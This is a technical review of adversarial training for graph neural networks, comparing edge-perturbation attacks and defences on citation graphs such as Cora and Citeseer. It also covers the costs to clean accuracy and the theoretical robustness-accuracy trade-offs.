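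Mujkanovic and colleagues ran these tests on five splits each of Cora-ML and Citeseer. They plot a model's accuracy as the attack budget increases, and measure robustness as the area between that curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. A score of 0% means the model does no better than that network, and 100% means perfect accuracy at every budget. Adaptive attacks lowered the defences' scores by 40% on average, and almost half of the defences did worse than a plain GCN.

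In *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied each of these attacks to every model. The table gives scores on the same scale for evasion attacks on Cora. It leaves out the seventh defence, ProGNN, which cleans the graph during training and would need retraining after each evasion attack.

| Defence | How it works | Edges chosen against a GCN | Edges chosen against this defence |
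|---|---|---|---|
| None (GCN) | – | 34% | 34% |
| RobustGCN | Gives less weight to uncertain hidden values | 34% | 31% |
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between dissimilar nodes | 42% | 36% |
| GNNGuard | Weakens such edges in every layer | 46% | 37% |
| GRAND | Trains on randomly altered copies of the data | 43% | 41% |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbours with a soft median | 44% | 42% |
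| SVD-GCN | Keeps only broad patterns in the graph | 35% | 2% |

GNNGuard appears to improve on a GCN by 12 points when the attacker ignores the defence, but by only 3 when the attacker takes it into account.

Mujkanovic and colleagues left adversarial training out of the seven defenses they tested, partly because of the computation that an adaptive poisoning attack would need. They also argued that adversarial training on an already poisoned graph might reinforce the poison, and they considered the method unproven because its gains so far had come from additions such as self-training.

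Gosch and colleagues used adaptive attacks, since PR-BCD and LR-BCD followed the gradients of each trained model. An adversarially trained GPRGNN has no filter for the attacker to work around, so attacking it directly is a reasonable test. But any attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, because a stronger attack might do more damage.

Their own results show that the search can fall well short of the worst case. PR-BCD can make any set of changes that LR-BCD can, because it has the same global budget and no local limits. A perfect PR-BCD attack would therefore do at least as much damage. Yet on Citeseer at a budget of 25%, LR-BCD reduced an ordinary GAT's accuracy to 29.4%, while PR-BCD reduced it only to 35.7%. PR-BCD must have missed changes that would have lowered accuracy by at least six more points. Against adversarially trained GPRGNN, PR-BCD was the stronger attack on all four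 small citation networks, so those results don't show the same failure, but they don't prove that it found the worst case either.

### Can adversarial training teach incorrect information?

Training on altered graphs assumes that the correct labels stay the same. This assumption is safe for photographs, because a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a cat. Li and colleagues argue that it often fails for graphs when the only limit on changes is a budget for the whole graph. An attack that replaces all of a paper's citations can change the paper's most likely subject, but the model is still trained to predict the old one.

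Suppose a biology paper with ambiguous words cites two other biology papers, and the simulated attack replaces those citations with citations to economics papers. Another paper, which is about economics, has similar words and real citations to economics papers. The model has to label these two similar-looking papers differently. The easiest way to reduce the conflict is to stop using citations as evidence, which is consistent with the weights that GPRGNN learned under PR-BCD.

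Li and colleagues describe a real risk, but they overstate it when they call it the failure of traditional adversarial training. They do not measure how often the correct label changes, and GPRGNN gained robustness on unseen papers even when trained without local limits. They acknowledge that limits at each node or edge would be a feasible solution, and LR-BCD takes this approach.

Their own remedy, GOOD-AT, uses simulated attacks to train a detector instead of the classifier. It treats false edges as out-of-distribution, meaning that they come from a different source than the graph's real edges:

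1. Train a GCN on the clean graph and then leave its weights alone.
2. Attack it with PGD to produce a set of false edges.
3. Describe each edge by the features of its two nodes and the GCN's outputs for them.
4. Train a small neural network to distinguish the false edges from the original ones.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new attacks to get up to 20 detectors.
6. At test time, delete every edge that any detector flags, then classify the nodes with the GCN.

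The classifier never trains on misleading examples. The method also needs only one attack per detector, 20 in total, while LR-BCD training runs two in nearly every epoch.

When PGD changed 15% of the edges in Cora, an undefended GCN scored 66.4% and GOOD-AT scored 81.6%. (Another table in the same paper lists 76.8% for GOOD-AT with 20 detectors at that budget.) Li and colleagues also designed two adaptive attacks. One replaces any edge that the detectors flag, which lowered accuracy to 76.5%. The other adds the detectors' output to the loss that guides the search, and accuracy was 78.6%. They found that edges that could pass the detectors did little harm even to an undefended GCN. They hypothesize that an attacker has to choose between damaging edges and edges that are hard to detect, but a more thorough search might still find edges that are both.

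Li and colleagues' main tests were transductive, so the detectors trained on the test papers' real edges and could have memorised them. The same flaw affected earlier tests of adversarial training. Li and colleagues also ran an inductive test, with the test papers removed during training, and report that GOOD-AT again beat the other defences. The seven defences they compared it with did not include an adversarially trained GPRGNN.

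### Does the robustness carry over to other attacks?

A defender cannot know which attack will come, so a model should also withstand attacks it did not train on. Gosch and colleagues tested each adversarially trained GPRGNN with both PR-BCD and LR-BCD, which allows a partial check of this. The table shows how many points adversarial training added to self-training at a budget of 25%.

| Graph | Trained and tested with LR-BCD | Trained with PR-BCD, tested with LR-BCD | Trained and tested with PR-BCD | Trained with LR-BCD, tested with PR-BCD |
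|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 6.4 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Cora | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 0.1 |
| Cora-ML | 8.9 | 11.2 | 14.1 | 5.9 |
| Pubmed | 12.9 | 14.5 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

On three of the four graphs, training with PR-BCD protected the model from LR-BCD better than training with LR-BCD did. This makes sense because PR-BCD can make every change that LR-BCD can, and many more. Training with LR-BCD helps less against PR-BCD, and on Cora it gives no benefit. A defender who sets the local limits too tightly may therefore get little protection from attackers who ignore them. Gosch and colleagues say there is no clear way to determine the best limits, and they leave the choice to experts in each application.

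With 25% of Citeseer's edges changed, GPRGNN trained with PR-BCD was 7.2 points more accurate than ordinary GPRGNN under the PGD attack and 2.2 points more accurate under DICE. PGD is closely related to PR-BCD, so these results are only mild evidence that the defence works against unfamiliar attacks.

Larger attacks are harder to resist. Lee and Park tested models trained at a budget of 20% against PR-BCD at 50%. Adversarially trained GPRGNN was the most robust model apart from their own defence, but its accuracy fell to 48.5%.

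All of these attacks change edges between existing nodes. Gosch and colleagues did not test attacks that alter the papers' words or add new nodes. Altered words could be a particular problem for a model trained with PR-BCD, because it has learned to rely more on each paper's own text.

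## How much accuracy on clean graphs does it cost?

Adversarial training on edges usually raises or lowers clean accuracy by two points or less. The clearest losses are on OGB-arXiv, where two types of graph neural network lost 1.0 to 2.4 points. On the small citation networks, whether accuracy rises or falls often depends on which model is the baseline.

The table gives results from Gosch and colleagues, who trained against attacks on 20% of the edges, or 5% on OGB-arXiv. Each change is relative to the same type of network after ordinary training or after self-training alone. The last column gives the standard errors of the ordinary model and the adversarially trained one. SBM is a synthetic graph whose edges tend to join nodes of different classes.

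| Graph | Network | Training attack | Clean accuracy | Change from ordinary training | Change from self-training | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | GPRGNN | LR-BCD | 73.7% | −0.5 | 0.0 | 4.3, 3.0 |
| Citeseer | GPRGNN | PR-BCD | 72.6% | −1.6 | −1.1 | 4.3, 3.6 |
| Cora | GPRGNN | LR-BCD | 82.4% | +0.6 | −0.2 | 1.0, 0.9 |
| Cora | GPRGNN | PR-BCD | 79.9% | −2.0 | −2.8 | 1.0, 1.3 |
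| Cora-ML | GPRGNN | LR-BCD | 83.3% | −0.1 | −1.3 | 2.6, 1.2 |
| Cora-ML | GPRGNN | PR-BCD | 82.5% | −0.9 | −2.1 | 2.6, 0.8 |
| Pubmed | GPRGNN | LR-BCD | 80.5% | +1.7 | +1.4 | 1.0, 0.8 |
| Pubmed | GPRGNN | PR-BCD | 80.4% | +1.6 | +1.3 | 1.0, 0.5 |
| WikiCS | GPRGNN | LR-BCD | 73.3% | +0.5 | – | 1.1, 2.7 |
| WikiCS | GPRGNN | PR-BCD | 73.2% | +0.4 | – | 0.4, 0.2 |
| SBM | GPRGNN | LR-BCD | 85.5% | −1.0 | – | 2.1, 0.5 |
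| SBM | GPRGNN | PR-BCD | 85.5% | −0.4 | – | 4.9, 0.5 |
| Squirrel | GPRGNN | LR-BCD | 37.8% | −2.2 | – | 0.6, 1.4 |
| Squirrel | GPRGNN | PR-BCD | 38.4% | −2.0 | – | 0.9, 1.6 |
| OGB-arXiv | GPRGNN | LR-BCD | 70.9% | −1.0 | – | 0.1, 0.0 |
| OGB-arXiv | GPRGNN | PR-BCD | 70.3% | −1.6 | – | 0.1, 0.2 |
| OGB-arXiv | APPNP | LR-BCD | 68.2% | −2.4 | – | 0.2, 0.1 |
| OGB-arXiv | APPNP | PR-BCD | 68.2% | −2.4 | – | 0.2, 0.4 |

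The changes may be off by 0.1 because of rounding. For Citeseer, the errors are those of each model's lead over an ordinary GCN.

### The choice of baseline

GPRGNN trained with PR-BCD has a clean accuracy of 79.9% on Cora. This is the same as an ordinary GCN's, but 2.0 points lower than an ordinary GPRGNN's and 2.8 points lower than a self-trained GPRGNN's.

Gosch and colleagues write that greater robustness "does not imply a lower clean accuracy". In their example, GPRGNN trained with LR-BCD on Citeseer beat an ordinary GCN by 1.7 points on the clean graph. An ordinary GPRGNN beat the same GCN by 2.2 points, so most of that lead comes from the type of network.

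Their full results cover five types of network on Citeseer, Cora and Cora-ML and four on Pubmed, each with two training attacks, which gives 38 comparisons for each baseline. Clean accuracy was higher than with ordinary training in 25 cases and lower in 12, and the median change was a gain of about half a point. It was higher than with self-training alone in 15 cases and lower in 21, and the median change was a loss of 0.1 points.

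The two counts differ because self-training alone raised clean accuracy in 14 of 19 combinations of network and graph. Adversarial training on these graphs always included self-training, whose gains can hide a loss caused by the attacks. Self-training alone is therefore the better baseline for measuring how much clean accuracy the attacks remove. If the goal is to replace a system already in use, that system is the better baseline.

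### Three splits and a few hundred papers

The differences on the small graphs are hard to distinguish from chance. Cora's test set has about 248 papers, so GPRGNN's 2.8-point drop in accuracy there means it classified about seven fewer papers correctly.

Each result is also an average over only three random splits. With three splits, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors to either side of the average. For GPRGNN trained with PR-BCD on Cora, this interval runs from about 74% to 86%.

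Comparing two models on the same splits can be more precise, because both are tested on the same easy and hard papers. GPRGNN trained with LR-BCD beat the GCN on Cora by 2.6 points with a standard error of 0.2, although each model's own accuracy has a standard error of 0.9. Gosch and colleagues do not publish a standard error for the gap between adversarial training and self-training. If the published errors were independent, the 2.8-point loss would be about 2.4 standard errors. With three splits, the loss would need to be three or four standard errors to count as clear evidence.

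One failed run can also dominate an average. ChebNetII trained with LR-BCD on Cora scored 6.7 points below the GCN, with a standard error of 9.6. These numbers would be consistent with two normal runs and one that ended more than 20 points lower. When trained with PR-BCD, a less restricted attack, the same network scored 1.5 points above the GCN.

On OGB-arXiv, which has a fixed split and a far larger test set, all four accuracy losses are at least five times their standard errors.

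### Cora measured a second time

Lee and Park repeated the experiment on Cora with nearly the same procedure. They list the graph at its full 2,708 papers, while Gosch and colleagues kept only the largest component. The table gives Lee and Park's clean accuracies, with margins of error between 0.7 and 2.3 points.

| Network | Ordinary | Self-trained | LR-BCD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.4% | 82.5% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
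| GAT | 76.4% | 79.4% | 80.7% | 78.8% |
| GPRGNN | 81.4% | 81.1% | 80.0% | 79.5% |
| APPNP | 82.1% | 82.3% | 82.4% | 81.2% |

GPRGNN was 1.6 points less accurate on clean graphs after PR-BCD training than after self-training. This difference is smaller than the two models' margins of error, 2.0 and 1.8 points. The GCN trained with PR-BCD lost 2.2 points, but it was still 0.9 points more accurate than an ordinary GCN.

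Across these four networks and two attacks, the two research groups' estimates of the loss in clean accuracy relative to self-training differ by 1.4 points on average, which is about as large as the loss itself. For the GCN, most of the disagreement comes from the self-trained baseline, which scored 80.5% in the first study and 82.5% in the second. After PR-BCD training, the GCN scored 81.0% in the first study and 80.3% in the second. The estimated effect of training on the attacks was therefore a gain of 0.5 points in the first study and a loss of 2.2 points in the second.

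PR-BCD training lowered accuracy on Cora in both studies, by 2.8 and 1.6 points for GPRGNN and by 1.0 and 1.1 points for APPNP. A small loss is therefore likely for these two networks, although neither study establishes it alone.

In the tests of AT-GSE by Liu and colleagues, GPRGNN models trained with LR-BCD or PR-BCD scored between 0.8 points lower and 1.2 points higher than ordinarily trained models on the four small citation networks.

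### Larger losses in recognising actions from skeletons

Adversarial training can reduce a graph network's accuracy on clean data much more when the attack changes continuous features. Tanaka, Kera and Kawamoto (2023), in *Fourier Analysis on Robustness of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied networks that recognise human actions from moving skeletons in the NTU RGB+D dataset. Each node is a body joint at one moment, with three coordinates, and the edges follow the bones.

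The attack uses PGD in its original form, with a limit on the total length of the perturbation. It shifts the joints by amounts too small to notice and leaves the edges unchanged. Tanaka and colleagues trained two networks, ST-GCN and TCA-GCN, on four kinds of input: joint positions, their movement between frames, the vectors between connected joints ("bones"), and the movement of those vectors.

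| Input | ST-GCN, ordinary → adversarial | Change | TCA-GCN, ordinary → adversarial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint positions | 85.3% → 79.8% | −5.5 | 89.4% → 82.1% | −7.3 |
| Joint movement | 84.8% → 73.1% | −11.7 | 86.7% → 77.2% | −9.5 |
| Bones | 85.4% → 79.7% | −5.7 | 89.2% → 82.2% | −7.0 |
| Bone movement | 84.4% → 76.0% | −8.4 | 86.3% → 78.4% | −7.9 |

All eight models lost at least 5.5 percentage points of accuracy on clean data but became far more robust to attacks. Under the weakest attack tested, ST-GCN's accuracy on joint positions rose from 26.3% to 74.6%, and under the strongest from 1.6% to 47.7%.

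These losses are little evidence about the effect of changed edges, since the edges never change. They do fit Kong and colleagues' explanation for FLAG's small gains in clean accuracy, that the type of feature matters. Joint coordinates are continuous, like pixel brightness, whereas word indicators are not. The training goals also differ, since FLAG is meant to improve clean accuracy, while the skeleton models were trained entirely on attacked examples to resist a stated attack.

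### Classifying whole graphs

Graph classification assigns one label to an entire graph. When Zhang and colleagues trained prompts for this task on molecules, the adversarial loss alone lowered clean performance on BACE, but using all three of their losses raised it above that of clean training. They say the loss that penalises disagreement between clean and attacked predictions eases the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

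Gosch and colleagues' edge-training procedure uses no clean loss after its ten-epoch warm-up. Part of its drop in accuracy on clean graphs may therefore be avoidable, although a result from molecules and prompts may not apply to citation networks.

*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* tested adversarial training on a GCN and on Graphormer, a graph transformer. The task was to detect fake news from the pattern of retweets. Each graph is a tree of users who shared one article, and the attacker adds users from other trees. Adversarial training made Graphormer much more robust but helped the GCN little.

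The test is too small to reveal a modest loss of clean accuracy. The attacks were run on 50 test graphs per dataset, so each misclassified graph lowers accuracy by two percentage points, and a true loss of one to three points would mean about one more error. Without an attack, an ordinary Graphormer classified 46 of the 50 graphs correctly on political news and 49 on celebrity news.

### Does a larger training budget cost more?

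Lee and Park argue that adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean graphs, and that most researchers keep the training budget low for this reason. A larger budget leaves fewer clean neighbourhoods to learn from and makes the altered ones less informative.

A rough calculation shows how quickly clean neighbourhoods disappear. The average paper in Cora-ML has 5.68 edges, so a budget ε puts about 5.68ε altered edges at each paper. A two-layer GCN is affected by alterations at the paper itself and at its neighbours, or 6.68 papers on average. If the attacker picked edges at random, the share of papers with no alteration in this area would be about

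e^(−5.68 × 6.68 × ε)

| Training budget | Papers with a clean neighbourhood |
|---|---|
| 1% | 68% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 20% | less than 0.1% |

Real attacks concentrate their changes, so more papers would have no altered edge nearby. But GPRGNN combines information from up to ten steps away, and even at a 1% budget nearly all papers would have an altered edge within that distance. A larger budget must therefore affect GPRGNN mainly by making already altered neighbourhoods worse.

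There are few direct measurements of how the budget affects clean accuracy. Zügner and Günnemann's larger budget for changed words lowered accuracy on Citeseer by two points. Gosch and colleagues tried a budget of 100% for edges in the transductive setting, and GPRGNN still had a clean accuracy of 82.0% on Cora. But that model had memorised labels guessed from the clean graph, so its accuracy does not show that large budgets are harmless on unseen papers.

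Comparing budgets across graphs is misleading, because attacking the same percentage of edges lowers accuracy by different amounts. On OGB-arXiv, an LR-BCD attack on 5% of the edges lowers an ordinary GPRGNN's accuracy by 17.3 points. On Cora, an attack on 10% of the edges lowers it by 12.4 points, and an attack on 25% lowers it by 20.1 points. The 5% training budget on OGB-arXiv is therefore about as severe as the 20% budget on Cora.

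### Papers with few citations

Average accuracy can hide losses on particular nodes. In *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that an ordinary GCN classifies nodes with few edges less accurately than well-connected ones on the clean Cora and Citeseer graphs. Most nodes in both graphs have few edges. Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN, two defences that clean the graph, showed the same gap after a poisoning attack with a 25% budget.

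Gosch et al. and Lee and Park both report clean accuracy only as an average over all test nodes, so how the loss from adversarial training varies with a node's number of edges has to be inferred. GPRGNN uses the same eleven distance weights for every paper in a citation graph. If training on papers with rewired citations reduces the weight given to neighbours, the reduction also applies to papers with dozens of genuine citations. Those papers may lose the most accuracy, since their neighbours provide the most reliable information. A paper with one citation has less neighbour information to lose, but accuracy on such papers is already low, and a small change in the score can change the predicted class.

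LR-BCD's local limits protect papers with few citations during training. It never changes the citation of a paper that has only one, and its stricter limit on OGB-arXiv protects every paper with fewer than four edges. PR-BCD can replace all of these citations. This may explain why GPRGNN usually kept more clean accuracy with LR-BCD. It scored higher than with PR-BCD on six of the eight graphs in the first table, tied on SBM and did worse only on Squirrel, but most of the gaps are small.

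### Why do the results disagree?

The number of training labels best fits the pattern of gains and losses in clean accuracy. On the four small citation networks and WikiCS, where training used 20 labels per class, GPRGNN's accuracy rose in five comparisons with ordinary training and fell in five. It fell in all eight comparisons on OGB-arXiv, whose training set is fully labelled, and on SBM and Squirrel, which also don't use the 20-label split.

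This pattern could arise because self-training supplies extra examples when labels are scarce, and because the attacks may discourage the network from fitting its few labels too closely. Both effects help less when labels are plentiful, so the harm from training on altered neighbourhoods is easier to see. But SBM and Squirrel also have low homophily, and OGB-arXiv is much larger than the other graphs, so the number of labels may not be the cause. Repeating the experiment with most of OGB-arXiv's labels hidden would help to settle this.

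Graph size alone is a poor explanation for the difference in clean accuracy. Pubmed is about eight times as large as Cora, yet PR-BCD training raised its clean accuracy and lowered Cora's. Attack severity doesn't explain the difference either. A 25% attack lowers an ordinary GPRGNN's accuracy by 24.8 points on Pubmed, more than on Cora, but training at the same 20% budget still improved Pubmed's clean accuracy.

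The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the type of GNN. In the first study, adversarial training never lowered GAT's clean accuracy relative to self-training, and on Cora it raised it by more than two points. GAT started below the GCN on all four small citation networks, so it had more room to improve. The GCN, which uses fixed weights for neighbours, changed little in either clean or robust accuracy. GPRGNN can reduce its reliance on neighbours, which makes it more robust but can also make it ignore useful citations.

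That reduction may not cause errors immediately. In the five-paper graph from earlier sections, halving the neighbour weight raises the loss on the clean graph from 0.508 to 0.886, but all five predictions stay correct. The prediction for paper C becomes undecided only when the weight reaches zero. A real network's confidence can likewise fall before its accuracy does, so stable accuracy does not mean that training left the model unchanged.

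The measured loss in clean accuracy depends on how both the adversarially trained model and the baseline are trained and selected. Gosch and colleagues kept the weights that did best under attack. Selecting them by clean accuracy instead might recover part of the loss, though it would reduce robustness. A badly trained baseline makes adversarial training look beneficial. Liu and colleagues reported that LR-BCD training raised GPRGNN's clean accuracy from 61.5% to 82.7% on a heterophilic SBM graph. On a similar graph, Gosch and colleagues reached 86.5% with ordinary training and 85.5% with LR-BCD. The 21-point gain that Liu and colleagues reported is therefore probably due to a badly trained baseline.

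### How often must attacks happen to justify the cost?

Whether a loss of one or two points matters depends on how often someone attacks the graph. Suppose adversarial training loses L points on clean graphs and gains G points on attacked ones. It raises average accuracy if the share of graphs under attack is above

L / (L + G)

The table applies this to the results of Gosch and colleagues. Every test uses the same attack as the training. The baseline is self-training on the small graphs and ordinary training on OGB-arXiv. The attacker can change up to 25% of the edges on the small graphs and up to 10% on OGB-arXiv.

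| Graph and network | Training attack | Clean change | Change under attack | Share of attacks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, GPRGNN | PR-BCD | −1.1 | +6.7 | 14% |
| Cora, GPRGNN | LR-BCD | −0.2 | +2.4 | 8% |
| Cora, GPRGNN | PR-BCD | −2.8 | +5.5 | 34% |
| Cora-ML, GPRGNN | LR-BCD | −1.3 | +8.9 | 13% |
| Cora-ML, GPRGNN | PR-BCD | −2.1 | +14.1 | 13% |
| Pubmed, GPRGNN | PR-BCD | +1.3 | +18.0 | none |
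| OGB-arXiv, GPRGNN | LR-BCD | −1.0 | +1.2 | 45% |
| OGB-arXiv, APPNP | LR-BCD | −2.4 | +5.6 | 30% |
| OGB-arXiv, GPRGNN | PR-BCD | −1.6 | −5.9 | never worthwhile |

All the uncertainty in the accuracies carries over to these shares, which also weight every error equally. Where a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake, as in fraud detection, a defender could accept the loss of accuracy on clean graphs even if attacks were much rarer.

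Adversarial training can raise average accuracy even when it causes a large loss on clean data, if enough inputs are attacked. ST-GCN lost 5.5 points on clean joint positions but gained 48.3 under the weakest attack, so its average accuracy would rise once more than about 10% of inputs were attacked. GPRGNN on OGB-arXiv lost only 1.0 point with LR-BCD training, but it gained so little robustness that almost half of all graphs would have to be attacked to offset the loss. Lighter attacks also leave less damage to prevent. With 10% of Cora's edges changed, LR-BCD training did no better than self-training, so no rate of attack would offset its 0.2-point loss on clean data.

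## Must a robust graph model be less accurate?

A robust model has to lose much clean accuracy only if the attacks it must withstand can make a node's neighbours useless as evidence. The most robust model then ignores the neighbours, so on a clean graph it loses the accuracy they would have added. Against weaker attacks, a model can keep using the neighbours and lose little or no accuracy. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack on a graph, and under one definition there is no trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy.

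### An artificial task where the loss is unavoidable

The best-known argument for a necessary trade-off comes from research on images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a task with two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Each example has one strong feature, which equals the class with probability p and the opposite class otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean η times the class.

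With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the class only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A model trained for clean accuracy will therefore rely on this average more than on the strong feature, which is right only 95% of the time.

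An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03 (or the reverse), so that the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The strong feature hardly changes. A model that relies on the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time.

No other classifier can escape the problem, because it must give some answer when the strong feature and the weak features point to different classes. On clean data, such conflicts make up 5% of examples, and the weak features are right. Under attack, they make up 95% of examples, and the strong feature is right. Suppose a classifier sides with the weak features in a share c of conflicts. Then

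clean accuracy = p + (1 − p)c

robust accuracy ≤ p(1 − c)

If δ is the clean error, the first line gives 1 − c = δ/(1 − p). Putting this into the second line gives the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues:

robust accuracy ≤ pδ / (1 − p)

The two lines assume that the classifier always follows the evidence when both kinds of feature agree. The full proof gives the same bound without this assumption. For p = 0.95, the bound is 19δ.

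| Share of conflicts decided by the weak features | Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 95% |
| 20% | 96% | 76% |
| 80% | 99% | 19% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

Each extra point of clean accuracy lowers robust accuracy by 19 points. More training data would not help, since the bound applies even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, for a simple linear classifier and slightly larger η, ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training sets the weights of the weak features to zero, and both clean and robust accuracy are then exactly p.

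Results on real photographs are similar. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 92.2% and a robust accuracy of zero against shifts of 8/255 in each pixel value. Adversarial training gave 79.6% clean accuracy and 41.9% robust accuracy. Training on half clean and half attacked images gave 84.7% and 37.6%, so mixing in clean images recovered some clean accuracy but reduced robustness.

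### Splitting robust error into two parts

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error, or clean error, is the share of inputs that the model misclassifies without any attack. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that are close enough to the boundary between classes for an attacker to push them across.

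Their toy example divides the line from 0 to 1 into narrow stripes that alternate between two classes. Suppose each stripe is 0.1 wide and the attacker can move a point by 0.1. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but every point is within reach of a stripe of the other class, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%, compared with 100% for the perfect classifier.

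The training method built on this identity, TRADES, minimises

E [ ℓ(f(X), Y) + (1/λ) max ℓ(f(X), f(X′)) ]

X is the clean input, Y its label and X′ an attacked version of X. The first term rewards accuracy on clean data. The second, weighted by 1/λ, penalises predictions that change under attack, much like the penalty in virtual adversarial training. The table shows the results as Zhang and colleagues raised that weight on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

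| Weight 1/λ | MNIST, clean | MNIST, robust | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 94.8% | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 95.7% | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The same method lowered clean accuracy by almost 10 points on CIFAR-10 and by a quarter of a point on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because digits are easier to classify.

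The identity itself does not imply a trade-off, because it holds for every model, and nothing in it prevents a model from reducing boundary error while natural error stays the same. This is roughly what happened when Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN with LR-BCD on Cora-ML: robust error at a 25% budget fell by 17 points, while clean error hardly changed. (With one attack shared by all nodes, the gap between the two errors is only a net figure, since an attack can also correct a few mistakes by accident.)

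TRADES keeps the clean loss for every example, while plain adversarial training on a graph keeps it only for the nodes that Lee and Park call unaffected by the attack.

### A paper with five neighbours

A small calculation shows how the argument carries over to graphs. Suppose there are two classes and that a paper's own words indicate its class correctly with probability 0.7. The paper has five neighbours, and each of them independently belongs to the same class with probability 0.8. A majority vote of the neighbours is right if at least three share the paper's class:

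0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.328 + 0.410 + 0.205 = 0.942

An attacker can swap a neighbour of the right class for one of the wrong class. After one swap, the vote is right only if at least four of the original neighbours shared the paper's class, which has a probability of 0.737. After two swaps, it is right only if all five did, and the probability falls to 0.328.

A defender who must choose between relying on the neighbours and relying on the words should pick the one with the higher worst-case accuracy. If an attacker can make one swap, the neighbours give 74% and the words 70%, so the defender keeps the neighbours and clean accuracy stays at 94%. If the attacker can make two swaps, the neighbours give only 33%, so the defender switches to the words and clean accuracy falls by 24 points, to 70%.

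The defender could also combine the two kinds of evidence by following the neighbours only when they largely agree and otherwise using the words. The table includes two more rules that do this.

| Rule | Clean | One swap | Two swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority of neighbours | 94.2% | 73.7% | 32.8% |
| Follow the neighbours if at least four agree, otherwise the words | 91.6% | 75.8% | 51.6% |
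| Follow the neighbours if all five agree, otherwise the words | 79.8% | 69.5% | 65.9% |
| Follow the words | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

Against one swap, the best of these rules loses 2.6 points of clean accuracy and gains 2.1 points under attack. Against two swaps, no possible rule beats using the words alone. The attacker can turn any five neighbours into a three-to-two split and make the majority favour the correct class exactly half the time. The neighbours then carry no information about the paper's class, so no classifier can be right more than 70% of the time.

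A node's words correspond to the strong feature in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, and its neighbours correspond to the weak features. Together, the neighbours predict the node's label more accurately than the words do, but an attacker can make them indicate the wrong label.

The usual local budget in the experiments of Gosch and colleagues allows two edge changes at a paper with five edges, which is enough for one swap (one deletion and one addition). Adding two false neighbours or deleting two real ones would also leave the vote at 74%. Under this budget, the neighbours in the example remain worth using. With only a global budget, an attacker can make four or more changes at the same paper, and the neighbours are then no longer worth using.

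### Models that learn to ignore the graph

Like this defender, GPRGNN made almost no use of the edges on Karate Club after training without local limits. Gosch and colleagues found that the weights it learned on Citeseer under PR-BCD closely resembled those its designers had associated with graphs whose edges carry no information.

It is less clear how much this happens on larger graphs. On Cora, clean accuracy fell by only two or three points, far less than in the five-neighbour example. The model may still have used citations. Or it may have learned enough about the words through self-training to do without citations, since the labels it learned from came from a model that did use them.

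The synthetic graphs give a better test because their best possible accuracy is known. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by four of the same researchers, found that the best classifier without access to the edges is right 76.5% of the time on nodes with this kind of feature. Adversarially trained GPRGNN had a clean accuracy of 85.5% with either PR-BCD or LR-BCD training, so it must have been using the edges.

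In fact, the model may have relied too much on the edges. When the attacker could change 25% of them, its accuracy was 67.0% under LR-BCD and 60.9% under PR-BCD. A classifier that ignored the edges would have stayed close to 76.5%, or slightly below, because it would have to learn from a limited sample. If only accuracy under these attacks mattered, ignoring the graph would have been better, but adversarial training did not find that solution. Training therefore does not always reach the solution that is best for the defender in theory.

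Gosch and colleagues measured how many edges an attacker must change on OGB-arXiv before a graph model becomes less accurate than a network that doesn't use edges. GPRGNN trained with LR-BCD at a 10% budget reached that point after twice as many changes as the ordinary model.

### When the correct answer changes

The argument so far depends on the correct class staying the same however many neighbours the attacker replaces. *Revisiting Robustness* disputes this and argues that a good classifier should change its prediction once the altered citations make another class more likely.

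To make this precise, the paper introduces a reference classifier g, which gives the correct answer for any graph, clean or altered. An altered graph is adversarial for a model f at a node only if three conditions hold:

1. On the clean graph, f and g agree.
2. The alteration leaves the answer of g unchanged.
3. The alteration changes the answer of f.

The opposite failure is over-robustness, where f and g also agree on the clean graph, but the alteration changes g's output and not f's.

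For g, the paper uses the Bayes classifier, which picks the most likely class given everything in the graph. In the five-neighbour example, this is the majority vote. The words can't overturn even a three-to-two majority, because one neighbour is stronger evidence (odds of 4 to 1) than the words (odds of 7 to 3). One swap can change the most likely class for 26% of papers, two swaps for 67%, and three for all of them. No attack on the edges can change the answer of a classifier that uses only the words, but with two swaps allowed, this classifier is over-robust on 45% of papers.

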